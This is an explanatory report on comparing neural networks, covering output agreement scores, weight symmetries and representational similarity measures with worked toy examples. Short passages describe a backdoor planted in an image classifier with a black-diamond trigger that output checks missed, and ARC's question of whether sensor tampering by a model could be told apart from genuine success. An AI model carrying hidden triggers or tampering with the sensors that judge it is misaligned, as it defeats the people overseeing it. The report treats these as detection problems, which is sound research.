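# Measuring whether two neural networks compute the same thing: output agreement, representational similarity and influence weighting

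## What does it mean for two networks to compute the same thing?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which training sets step by step. Two networks that learn the same task usually end up with different weights but often give nearly the same outputs. Researchers who compare networks want to know whether the two only give the same outputs or also compute them in the same way.

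The question comes up whenever one model replaces another. Engineers distil a large model by training a small one to copy its outputs, fine-tune a model by training it further on new data, and compress a model by dropping weights or storing them with fewer digits. The new model may score as well as the old one on a test set, and someone then has to decide whether that is enough. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the available measures, lists studying distillation and model updates among their uses. The question also matters to auditors, who want to know whether a hidden mechanism lies behind good behaviour (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Same behavior, different mechanism*).

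This also determines whether an explanation of a model is any good. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out which steps a network goes through, often study a small part extracted from a model or a simpler substitute for it. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, warn that a substitute can reproduce a model's internal activity almost perfectly using rough heuristics that the original does not use. An explanation based on that substitute would describe a different algorithm from the model's own.

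### Layers, hidden activity and readouts

Most neural networks are made of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and each number that a hidden layer produces is the activity of one of its units, or neurons.

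Running N inputs through a network and recording the activity of the D units in one hidden layer gives a matrix with N rows, one per input, and D columns, one per unit. Researchers call this matrix the layer's representation. Most comparisons of hidden layers start from two such matrices, one per network, recorded on the same inputs.

The columns for a hidden layer have no natural order, because nobody chose which neuron comes first. Each output column, however, stands for a particular class, so two digit classifiers both have a column for "seven". Klabunde and colleagues give this as a reason not to apply hidden-layer measures to outputs. A measure that ignores column order would treat two models as equivalent even if they put all their confidence on different classes.

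The readout is the step that turns hidden activity into an output. For a network with one hidden layer, the whole computation fits on a line:

f(x) = a₁·σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂·σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + a_D·σ(w_D·x + b_D)

Here σ is the nonlinear function, w and b are a unit's incoming weights and its constant offset, and a is its readout weight. A unit with a = 0 has no effect on the output, however active it is. A component is a part of the network that a researcher can examine or alter separately. Components include units, attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and learned features, which are patterns of activity spread over many units.

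### Four claims that sound alike

"These two networks compute the same thing" can mean at least four things, and evidence for the weakest does little for the strongest.

In the weakest sense, two networks compute the same thing if they give the same outputs on the inputs tested. Sohail and Ali (2025), writing about programs in general in *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity*, point out that anyone can check this by running both and comparing. Passing this check shows little, because infinitely many algorithms agree on any finite set of inputs. Klabunde and colleagues add that high agreement may only mean that the inputs were easy, and that inputs unlike the training data tend to bring out differences.

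Two networks can also be said to compute the same thing if their outputs agree on every possible input. Sohail and Ali note that no general procedure can decide this for arbitrary programs and an infinite set of inputs, though restricted families of networks are more tractable. Networks that agree on every tested input may still differ on others, for example if one contains a backdoor, a rule that stays inactive until a chosen trigger appears. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues planted a backdoor in a classifier of house-number photographs by adding a small black diamond to a tenth of the training images and relabelling those images as "9". The usual comparisons of outputs on clean photographs did not detect the change.

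A third claim concerns the hidden layers: they hold the same information. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, make this exact. Take two representations Z₁ and Z₂ and a task Y, such as naming the digit in an image. The two match with respect to Y if

I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = 0,

which says that whoever knows either representation learns nothing more about Y from the other. The most demanding version takes the input itself as Y. Two layers that pass it also match on every task that is a function of the input. But "information" is a generous word here, since it includes facts that the rest of the network may have no means of extracting. Almudévar and Ortega therefore also define a version that counts only what a limited family of predictors, say linear ones, can get out.

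Two networks with the same information in their hidden layers can still produce different outputs, because they can use that information differently. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) proved that two-layer linear networks can compute the same function with many different hidden-layer representations, and can also compute different functions from the same representation. The four claims can therefore be ranked by strength only if each one includes those ranked below it.

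The strongest claim is that both networks use the same mechanism, meaning the same internal steps from input to output. Sohail and Ali give an example of two programs that return the same answer by different steps. One searches the whole numbers below 10,000 for solutions of 2ⁿ − 7 = x² and returns the largest x, which is 181. The other returns 181 without searching. As Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) recount in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn named this difference decades ago. He called two systems weakly equivalent if they compute the same input-output function, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm built from the same basic operations. David Marr drew a similar line between what a system computes and how. Richardson and colleagues think Pylyshyn's strong standard asks too much of a comparison between a brain and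 a computer, but two networks of the same design could at least meet it.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, built networks that perform the same task using different algorithms. The task is to decide whether a list of ten numbers is a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms for it by hand. Four sort the list and check the result, and two look for duplicates by counting. They then built 100 network variants of each algorithm, and all 600 networks reached at least 96% accuracy. Because the researchers built the algorithms in, this shows only that several mechanisms can produce the same behaviour.

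He and colleagues trained 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to track whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The team then copied the activity of chosen hidden units from one run into another and found the smallest number of units that made the output follow the donor run more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

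Whether two networks share a mechanism depends on which differences count. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues hold that a similarity score should not depend on whether a mechanism sits in one neuron or is spread over many. On that view, a network that stores parity in three units may be doing exactly the same thing as one that stores it in two. Sun and Toneva's sorters count as four mechanisms if the details of each procedure matter, but as one if it only matters that the network sorts. Sun and Toneva therefore tie their definition to a chosen level of abstraction. It is hard to see how anyone could avoid doing this, and a claim that two networks share a mechanism is incomplete unless it states the level.

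### Different weights, same function

Comparing the weights directly is unreliable, because many different settings of the weights give exactly the same function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the symmetries that cause this, two of which are easy to see in the formula above.

The first is reordering. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, only changes the order of the terms in the sum. A layer of d units has d! orderings, so ten units allow 3,628,800 versions of the same network. The second is rescaling, which works for ReLU because doubling its input doubles its output. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and offset by any positive number and dividing its readout weight by the same number changes nothing downstream. For example, a unit with incoming weight 2 and readout weight 3 turns an input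 of 1 into 6, and so does a unit with weights 4 and 1.5. Every ReLU unit can be rescaled in this way, independently of the others, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) sets out. Functions such as the sigmoid and tanh, which flatten out for large inputs, do not allow this rescaling.

Reordering neurons only shuffles the columns of the activity table, while rescaling them changes the numbers in the columns. Other changes that preserve the function add columns. Braun and colleagues add "nuisance" neurons, which have arbitrary incoming weights and a readout weight of zero, or duplicate a neuron and halve the outgoing weights of both copies. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) proves that in networks with one hidden layer, a broad class of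 such changes amounts to adding, duplicating or scaling columns of the table.

That leaves a lot of freedom. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on handwritten digits, then adjusted it until its hidden activity on 1,024 training images, plotted together, formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted label of every training image stayed the same. (This shows agreement on tested inputs only, but they also scrambled the hidden layer with changes that leave the function exactly intact.)

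The extreme examples were constructed deliberately, and there are reasons to expect the hidden layers of ordinary networks to be less arbitrary. Braun and colleagues show that in linear networks, the solutions that best withstand noise in the weights have hidden layers whose pattern of similarities is fully determined by the training data. Theiss and colleagues find that, under certain conditions, minimising the total size of the weights rules out idle units. Training often penalises large weights, but experiments are needed to show whether the penalty is strong enough to do this in a large model.

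### One term, several meanings

Researchers call this "functional similarity", but they use the term in conflicting ways. Klabunde and colleagues use it for outputs alone. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) applies it to stitching, where an experimenter connects the first half of one network to the second half of another and checks whether the hybrid still works. Almudévar and Ortega use it to mean that two hidden layers hold the same information about a task.

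Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, set a stricter standard than any of these, arguing that functional similarity should reflect whether two models use similar cues in the input. They cite earlier work in which networks that relied on different visual cues could still pass a stitching test, a result they call misleading. Because these definitions differ, two papers can both report "high functional similarity" and have found quite different things.

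In this report, output agreement means how often two models give the same outputs on the same inputs, or how close their outputs are. Functional similarity means the degree to which two models, or parts of them, compute the same thing at a stated level. Representational similarity means how alike their hidden activity is on the same inputs, ignoring differences that someone has judged irrelevant, such as the order of the units. In The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, the neuroscientist Alex Williams cites a review that found well over 30 methods in use for measuring representational similarity, and says the field is still working out how to get from a score to a mechanism.

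### Three toy networks

A small example shows how these ideas differ. There are two inputs, x1 and x2, each either +1 or −1, which gives four possible input pairs. Three networks each have a hidden layer of two units. In all three, the output equals the first unit, and the second unit has a readout weight of zero. Network A has hidden units (x1, 3·x2), network B has (x1, 3·x1·x2) and network C has (x1·x2, 3·x2). How earlier layers might compute the product x1·x2 does not matter here.

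| Input (x1, x2) | A: hidden units | B: hidden units | C: hidden units | Output of A | Output of B | Output of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | (1, 3) | (1, 3) | (1, 3) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (+1, −1) | (1, −3) | (1, −3) | (−1, −3) | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| (−1, +1) | (−1, 3) | (−1, −3) | (−1, 3) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| (−1, −1) | (−1, −3) | (−1, 3) | (1, −3) | −1 | −1 | 1 |

A and B agree on all four possible inputs, so for them agreement on the tested inputs is also agreement on every input. A and C agree only when x2 is +1, which is half the time and no better than chance.

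In the hidden layers, by contrast, A is more similar to C than to B. A and C share their second unit, which is three times as large as the first and so accounts for nine tenths of the layer's variance (9 parts out of 1 + 9). A and B share only the smaller first unit.

Two networks can hold the same information in their hidden layers and still compute different functions. In each of the three networks, the two hidden numbers are enough to work out both x1 and x2. In B, for example, multiplying the units gives 3·x2. All three hidden layers therefore hold the same information by Almudévar and Ortega's unrestricted definition, but C computes a different function. The layers differ if only linear predictors are allowed, because no weighted sum of B's units predicts x2 at all, and none of C's predicts x1.

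As for mechanism, ablating the second unit (setting it to zero) changes no output in any of the networks. Sohail and Ali discuss the same situation in ordinary code, with one program that checks whether a² + b² = c² and another that does the same but also adds two factorials and never uses the sum. They would remove the dead code before comparing the programs, though they also call the two meaningfully different because the extra sum takes time and memory. With the idle units removed, A is identical to B but not to C.

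Theiss and colleagues produced the same effect as this artificial toy in small trained networks. Gradient descent, the standard training method, produced two families of solutions to XOR, the task of telling whether exactly one of two inputs is on. They added a unit of the kind found in one family to a network from the other, gave it a readout weight of zero, then duplicated and enlarged that unit. The network's hidden layer came to resemble those of the unit's original family, while its function stayed exactly the same.

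Whether A is more similar to B or to C depends on the measure. A score such as centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares which inputs produce similar activity in two layers. It includes all of the activity, so the large idle unit mostly determines the result. Influence weighting is a family of methods with no single agreed formula. These methods weight each component by how much the output depends on it, so the idle unit has no effect on the result.

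## How much does agreement on outputs show?

The three toy networks have only four possible inputs, so a reader can check every output. Real models have too many possible inputs for that, so researchers run both models on a sample of inputs and score how well the outputs match. The common scores differ in what counts as a match and in how they account for matches that happen by chance.

### Agreement, confidence and chance

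The agreement rate is the share of test inputs on which two models give the same answer. It requires no answer key and works on any model that someone can query. Its main weakness is that two accurate models must agree on most inputs, even if they compute their answers differently. For example, two models that are each wrong on 10% of inputs can disagree on at most 20% of them, so they agree on at least 80%.

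The agreement rate also ignores confidence. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two options. If one model assigns them probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 and a second assigns 0.51 and 0.49, their top answers differ although their probabilities are almost the same. A third model that assigns 0.99 and 0.01 has the same top answer as the second, although the third is nearly certain and the second is close to guessing.

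A divergence compares the probabilities themselves. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for one input is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y)·log(p(y)/q(y)),

summed over the possible answers y. Researchers then average it over the inputs. It is zero only when the two models give identical probabilities. With natural logarithms it comes to about 0.0008 for the two near-identical models above and 0.62 for the confident model and the guesser. Swapping p and q changes the value, so some researchers prefer the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model with the average of the two. Neither allows for accuracy: two models that are confident and usually right will have a low divergence for that reason alone.

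Cohen's kappa, which social scientists use to compare human raters, does subtract chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Its value depends on how chance agreement is defined. The ordinary version calculates this from how often each model gives each answer. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) instead applies the formula to whether each answer is right or wrong, and calls the result error consistency. For models with accuracies p₁ and p₂, chance agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

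Suppose two models answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions, each gets 900 right, and they agree on 96% of the questions. If their errors were independent, we would expect them to agree on only 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%.

| | Independent errors | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 880 |
| Exactly one right | 180 | 40 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 80 |
| Agreement rate | 82% | 96% |
| Error consistency | 0 | 0.78 |
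| Ordinary kappa, if each model says "yes" half the time | 0.64 | 0.92 |

Error consistency is (0.96 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.78, where 0.96 is the observed share of inputs on which the models are both right or both wrong, and 0.82 is the share expected if their errors were independent. Ordinary kappa is well above zero even when the errors are independent, because both models are right most of the time. Error consistency corrects for this, so it measures the overlap in their mistakes.

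Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) proved in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when two models are equally accurate, kappa equals a copying rate. The kappa of 0.78 is therefore the agreement we would see if one model copied the other on 78% of the questions and answered independently on the rest.

This reading is unreliable when the models differ in accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time and one that is right 75% of the time must disagree on at least a fifth of yes-or-no questions, which caps their error consistency at about 0.27. If exactly one model is perfect, the score is 0 however good the other is, and if both are perfect, the score is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. The score is also noisy. In Klein and colleagues' simulations, a 95% confidence interval spanned about 0.2 even with 400 trials. When they reanalyzed two well-known benchmarks,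 many of the reported differences between vision models were within the noise.

Error consistency also counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel and colleagues designed chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA) for multiple-choice questions to correct this and to take account of confidence. It uses the kappa formula with new ingredients:

observed = average over questions of Σ p₁(o)·p₂(o)

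expected = p̄₁·p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1/(k − 1)

The sum runs over the options o, k is the number of options, and p̄ is the average probability that a model gives to the correct option. The observed term is the chance that the two models would choose the same option if each sampled its answer from its own probabilities. If two fully confident models both answer the same 60% of four-option questions correctly and always choose different wrong options on the rest, their error consistency is 1, the maximum, but their CAPA is about 0.32.

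On yes-or-no questions, a model that always gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 has a CAPA of 0 with an exact copy of itself. This is because two random draws from those probabilities match 52% of the time, which is also the rate expected by chance. The KL divergence between the model and its copy is 0, which means their probabilities are identical. A low CAPA can therefore mean that two models share the same uncertainty, unless the researcher replaces the probabilities with each model's top choice.

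*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer on questions that at least one of them gets wrong. In the worked case, they do so on 80 of 120 such questions, compared with 10 of 190 if their errors were independent. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that errors can be correlated very differently even when agreement scores are equal. For example, two agents voting on whether to approve something might share their mistakes on bad items but not on good ones, and a score pooled over all items combines the two cases.

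Goel and colleagues used CAPA to compare 130 language models from a public leaderboard. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its band. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The team calls CAPA a measure of functional similarity, meaning similarity of input-output behaviour, but also treats shared mistakes as a proxy for shared mechanisms, citing Geirhos and colleagues in support.

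Geirhos and colleagues call similar errors a necessary but not sufficient condition for similar strategies. Low error consistency is therefore evidence against a shared strategy, while high consistency only leaves one possible. Two models could also give the same "wrong" answers because their training data overlap or the answer key contains mistakes.

### Inputs that do not separate two rules

Correcting for chance does not help when two different rules give the same output on every test input. Suppose each test input contains two values, x1 and x2, each either +1 or −1, and one model outputs x1 while the other outputs x2. If x1 = x2 throughout the test set, the models always agree. If x1 and x2 are independent and each is +1 half the time, the models agree on half of the inputs. Their agreement rate is the share of test inputs on which x1 equals x2, so it depends on the test set as well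 as the models.

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with image classifiers on ordinary photographs and on altered pictures. People and networks were both about 96% accurate on ordinary photographs, where an object's shape and texture go together. Some of the altered pictures combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, so a rule based on shape and a rule based on texture would give different answers. Error consistency between people and networks was close to zero on these pictures and on line drawings. The networks were more consistent with one another than people were.

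Making such pictures required someone to suspect that texture mattered. For an unfamiliar model, nobody may know which pair of rules to separate.

Random testing can also miss rare inputs. If two models agree on all of 10,000 randomly drawn inputs, their true disagreement rate is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. That still allows up to about 300 disagreements in a million uses. An input that turns up once in a million has a 1% chance of being in the test, and a planted trigger such as the black diamond may have no chance of being in it.

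### When outputs constrain the hidden layers

Agreement on outputs would be stronger evidence that two networks compute the same thing if only a few internal arrangements could produce those outputs. Several mathematical results concern how many arrangements can, and they differ mainly in their assumptions.

Braun and colleagues worked out all the solutions for two-layer linear networks. Such a network computes ŷ = W₂W₁x, where W₁ turns the input x into hidden activity h and W₂ turns h into the output. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged but changes the hidden activity to Qh, which can stretch some directions and shrink others. For example, if the network has one hidden unit and the task is y = 6x, any two weights whose product is 6 solve it.

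Networks that fit the training data can have almost any pattern of similarities in the hidden layer, even if the overall map W₂W₁ must also be as small as possible. If the total squared size of the weights must be as small as possible, the data determine the pattern completely, and the hidden layer can differ only by a rotation or reflection. In the one-unit example, the two weights must then both be √6 or both be −√6. Their squares add up to 12, compared with 13 for weights of 2 and 3 and 37 for weights of 1 and 6. Minimising the combined squared size of the hidden activity and the readout weights also determines the pattern, though not always the same one.

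Testing outputs cannot reveal which kind of solution a network has, because test error depends only on the product W₂W₁. The extra error from random noise in the inputs also depends only on this product, since it is proportional to ‖W₂W₁‖². But with suitably scaled noise in the weights, the extra error grows with ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², where X stands for the training inputs, and this sum depends on the weights of each layer. Disturbing the weights can therefore distinguish networks that give the same outputs on every input. Similarly, in Braun and colleagues' ReLU digit classifiers, adding idle units, or duplicating or rescaling units, made accuracy fall faster when the weights were noisy.

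Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied the last hidden layer of models that choose among answers as follows:

p(y|x) ∝ exp(f(x)·g(y))

Here f(x) is the hidden activity for input x and g(y) is a learned vector for answer y. Many classifiers have this form, as do language models such as GPT-2. If two such models give exactly the same probability to every answer on every input, and their vectors span the whole space, then one model's hidden activity is an invertible linear transformation of the other's. This is consistent with Braun and colleagues' result, since Q is such a transformation. Whether the two layers count as "the same" depends on whether the comparison ignores stretching.

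Nearly equal outputs guarantee much less than exactly equal ones. Nielsen and colleagues constructed pairs of models that favour the same answer on each input but arrange their clusters of hidden activity differently, so that different answers are neighbours. As they increased the length of the answer vectors from 3 to 18, the KL divergence between the models' outputs fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for layers that match up to a linear transformation, never rose above 0.001.

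Longer vectors make both models more confident, until nearly all the probability is on one answer. The models still rank the remaining answers differently, but the KL divergence weights each answer by its probability, so these differences barely affect it.

Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance, based on how differences between log-probabilities vary. They prove that if this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the hidden layers is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions in the layer. The bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for the image classifiers they trained with two-dimensional layers. Two of these classifiers had almost the same test loss but were about 1.55 apart. One placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. Their KL divergence was about 1.1, which is not small, so the pair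 shows that networks can perform almost equally well with different hidden layers, but it does not illustrate the near-equality theorem. In a separate experiment on artificial data, wider networks had more similar output distributions and more similar hidden layers.

The most ambitious argument for inferring a network's internals from its outputs comes from neuroscience, where researchers compare networks with brains. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, argue that hard tasks have few efficient solutions, so networks that solve them must resemble one another internally. They call two layers weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant offset converts one layer's activity into the other's, and strongly aligned if individual units match one to one, apart from order and scale.

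Their first theorem shows that if two networks are weakly aligned both before and after a ReLU step, the used units must match. A unit is "used" if its input is positive for some of the task's inputs and negative for others, and its output affects the next layer. ReLU puts a bend in a network's response where a unit's input crosses zero. Linear maps can mix and stretch responses but cannot remove a bend, so the bends must fall in the same places in both networks, which requires the used units to match.

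The theorem also provides a measure of a task's difficulty, which is the smallest number m of used units with which a network of that design can reach a given loss. In a layer of d units, at least a fraction m/d must match units in the other network. For example, if a task needs 400 of a layer's 512 units, at least 78% of the layer's units have counterparts in the other network. A second theorem extends this to approximate alignment.

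A third theorem shows that if two networks of the same depth are weakly aligned at the final layer, and every layer is minimal, meaning it has no redundant units, then the networks are strongly aligned at every compared layer. Exceptions have probability zero when the weights are drawn at random from a smooth distribution. Yamins and Nayebi call this backward spread of alignment "zippering". In the approximate version, a mismatch at the final layer can grow by some factor at each step back, and they have not yet calculated these factors for standard designs.

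The theorems are strong but rest on strong assumptions. Minimality rules out the idle and duplicated units that Braun and colleagues added. Alignment at the final layer concerns the raw scores before they become probabilities, so matching answers are not enough to establish it. A small KL divergence is not enough either, since Nielsen and colleagues' constructed pairs have nearly equal probabilities but very different scores. Yamins and Nayebi say more work is needed on how close real networks are to minimal and whether training tends towards the exceptional weight settings. They think it reasonable to expect that trained networks use a large share of their units, but they have not measured this.

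The results also differ between parts of a transformer, the design behind most language models. Units inside the feedforward blocks can match one to one, but for the residual stream, the running total to which every block adds its result, the theory predicts only a match up to a linear map.

### Fifty transformers on one task

Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained 50 small transformers from different random starting points to tell elliptic curves of rank 0 from those of rank 1. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank describes how plentiful its solutions in fractions are. A curve of rank 0 has finitely many, and a curve of rank 1 has infinitely many. The models were given each curve's first 128 "Frobenius traces", numbers that come from counting the curve's solutions in arithmetic modulo primes. They were right on about 98.7%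 of rank-0 curves and 99.5% of rank-1 curves.

On average, two models agreed on 99.2% of the test curves, and every pair agreed on more than 98.8%. Most of this agreement follows from accuracy alone, since models this accurate would agree on about 98.2% of the curves even if their errors were independent. The average agreement corresponds to an error consistency of roughly 0.55, which means that two models share a little over half of their mistakes on average. This is well above chance, but not enough to make the models interchangeable. Konda interprets the remaining disagreements as small independent errors around one shared function.

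The weights looked very different. Konda mixed the weights of each pair of networks in varying proportions, and the error rate of the worst mixture ranged from 18% to 89% across pairs. But Konda did not reorder the neurons before mixing, so the symmetries of weight space could account for much of this error.

The models had a good deal in common internally. In all 50, the first layer gave at least twice as much attention to traces at prime positions as to the others. A linear readout from each model's final summary vector could also recover a quantity closely tied to the rank. Konda worked out a detailed circuit only for the model whose outputs were closest to those of the other models. In one layer of that model, 20 of the 512 neurons were enough to separate the ranks almost perfectly. The input weights of the most discriminating neuron followed a known formula, the Mestre–Nagao sum, with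 a rank correlation of 0.997.

This supports the idea that a demanding task leads networks to broadly similar solutions, but it doesn't show that the 50 networks are copies of one circuit. Traces at composite positions follow from those at primes, so favouring primes makes sense for any good solution. Attention was also a poor guide to exactly which positions mattered most. When Konda replaced activity at different positions in the central model, the trace at position 31 had the largest effect on the answer, yet it received almost no attention. Position 11 received the most attention but was not among the ten most influential. Looser checks found the same broad structure in the other models.

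### Two mechanisms behind one prediction

These comparisons all involve separate models, but a single model can also reach the same output by different mechanisms on different inputs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety, considers models that predict what sensors will show after some action. A reading may look good because things went well or because the action corrupted the sensors. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* asks whether an efficient procedure can always tell which mechanism produced the prediction for a given input.

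ARC's main example is the Fermat test for prime numbers. The test takes a number n, picks a smaller number a, and checks whether aⁿ leaves the same remainder as a when divided by n. Primes pass for every a, but so do some composites, called Carmichael numbers. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting one from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. A prime passes for a much simpler reason, which is that its only prime factor is itself. Only seven Carmichael numbers are below 10,000, so "n is prime" and "n passes for every a" agree on 99.93% of the whole numbers from 2 to 10,000.

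Better tests, such as Rabin–Miller, efficiently separate primes from Carmichael numbers, so this is not a counterexample. ARC's post says its author knew of no case in which two clearly distinct mechanisms produce the same output and no efficient method is known for telling them apart, but did not find this very reassuring. Mathematicians had the Fermat test long before they had a reliable replacement, and training might likewise produce a mechanism without producing any way to recognise it.

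The author guessed there was about a 20% chance that some precise version of the claim "distinct mechanisms can always be told apart" is true and strong enough to rule out undetected sensor tampering. If the claim is false, looking inside the model may not help either, because an efficient check may not exist. Safety would then have to rest on something else, such as sensors that are harder to tamper with than the task is to do.

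## How do representational measures compare hidden layers?

Representational measures start from two tables, X and Y, which record the activity of one layer from each network on the same n inputs, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. Researchers usually subtract each column's mean first. The tables can have different numbers of columns, and nobody knows in advance which columns correspond, if any do.

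A similarity measure turns the two tables into a single number, and its designer has to decide which differences to ignore. A measure is invariant to a change in a layer if that change doesn't affect the score. Most designers want invariance to the order of the units, but they agree less about invariance to stretching, which makes some patterns of activity in a layer larger and others smaller.

The three toy networks are a convenient test of representational measures. Their hidden units are (x1, 3·x2) in A, (x1, 3·x1·x2) in B and (x1·x2, 3·x2) in C. Only the first unit affects the output, so A and B always give the same output, and A and C do so half the time.

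### Distances between inputs

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids matching units at all. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced it in neuroscience in 2008, and researchers have since used it to compare brain areas, people and species. It starts by measuring how far apart each pair of inputs lies within one layer:

d_X(i, j) = ‖x_i − x_j‖²

where x_i is the row of activity for input i. It then does the same for the other layer and correlates the two lists of distances:

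RSA = correlation between d_X(i, j) and d_Y(i, j), over all pairs i < j.

Other versions of representational similarity analysis (RSA) use a different distance or correlate the ranks of the distances. Rotating, reflecting or shifting a layer's activations leaves every distance unchanged, and multiplying all distances by the same factor leaves the correlation unchanged. RSA therefore detects a difference between two layers only when the relative distances between inputs differ.

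In A, two inputs that differ only in x1 are 4 apart, two that differ only in x2 are 36 apart, and two that differ in both are 40 apart. The corresponding distances are 40, 36 and 4 in B, and 4, 40 and 36 in C. These distances have a correlation of −0.66 between A and B and 0.98 between A and C, so RSA ranks A as more similar to C than to B, while comparing their outputs gives the opposite ranking.

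### Canonical correlation and its variants

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for weighted sums of X's units that match weighted sums of Y's units. It first finds the weights w and s for which Xw and Ys have the highest possible correlation, ρ₁. It then finds the next best pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The simplest score is the average over all c pairs:

mean CCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_c) / c.

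Any invertible linear transformation of a layer, including stretching, leaves this score unchanged. The argument for this invariance is that the next layer starts by taking weighted sums, so it can undo the transformation. Two layers count as different only if one contains a pattern that no weighted sum of the other's units can reproduce. A and B share x1, but A's x2 is uncorrelated with B's x1·x2, so the canonical correlations are 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.5. A and C share x2 instead, and their mean correlation is also 0.5.

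Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argue in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that this invariance is too broad. They proved that any measure with it gives the same result for every layer whose activity has as many independent dimensions as there are inputs. Suppose each toy network gains a third unit that carries whichever of x1, x2 and x1·x2 it lacks. Linear combinations of the three units can then reproduce any centred pattern over the four inputs, so every canonical correlation becomes 1 and the measure can't distinguish the networks. This problem can arise in practice, because some layers of real image networks have more units than the training set has examples.

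Kornblith and colleagues also object that how much activity varies along a direction carries information, which CCA ignores. Gradient descent learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most. When they trained networks from different random starting points on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the largest principal components of the hidden layers (the directions along which activity varies most) looked alike. CCA gives the same score to two networks that match only in these large components as to two that match only in tiny ones.

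Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) discards the smallest components before running CCA, keeping just enough of the largest ones to account for a fixed share of the variance. In the toy networks, the idle unit carries 90% of the variance, so a cutoff of 80% keeps only that unit, and SVCCA is 0 for A and B and 1 for A and C. A cutoff of 95% keeps both units, and both scores return to 0.5.

Projection-weighted CCA keeps all the canonical correlations but does not count them equally. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, compared layers during training with the same layers at the end. Many of the canonical correlations kept changing long after the network's performance had settled. The team took these unsettled directions to be noise and gave them less weight:

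PWCCA = Σ αᵢρᵢ, with αᵢ proportional to Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, zⱼ⟩|.

Here hᵢ is the activity along the i-th canonical direction, scaled to length 1, and zⱼ is the activity of unit j. The weights add up to 1.

PWCCA weights each direction only by how much of the layer's own activity it accounts for, so it differs from influence weighting, which uses the direction's effect on the network's output. In A, the direction that determines the output gets a weight of 1/4 and the idle one gets 3/4. PWCCA is therefore 0.25 for A and B and 0.75 for A and C. Morcos and colleagues hypothesize that a direction's share of activity is linked to its importance.

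The measure can still reveal differences between real networks. Morcos and colleagues trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with correct labels and five with scrambled labels, which a network can only memorise. In the later layers, the networks trained on correct labels were more similar to one another than the memorising networks were. The memorising networks were no more similar to one another than to the networks trained on correct labels.

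### CKA, step by step

Kornblith and colleagues proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) as a measure that ignores rotation but not stretching. Its linear version is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Each entry of XᵀY comes from multiplying the activity of one unit in X by that of one unit in Y on every input and adding up the results. The score runs from 0 to 1.

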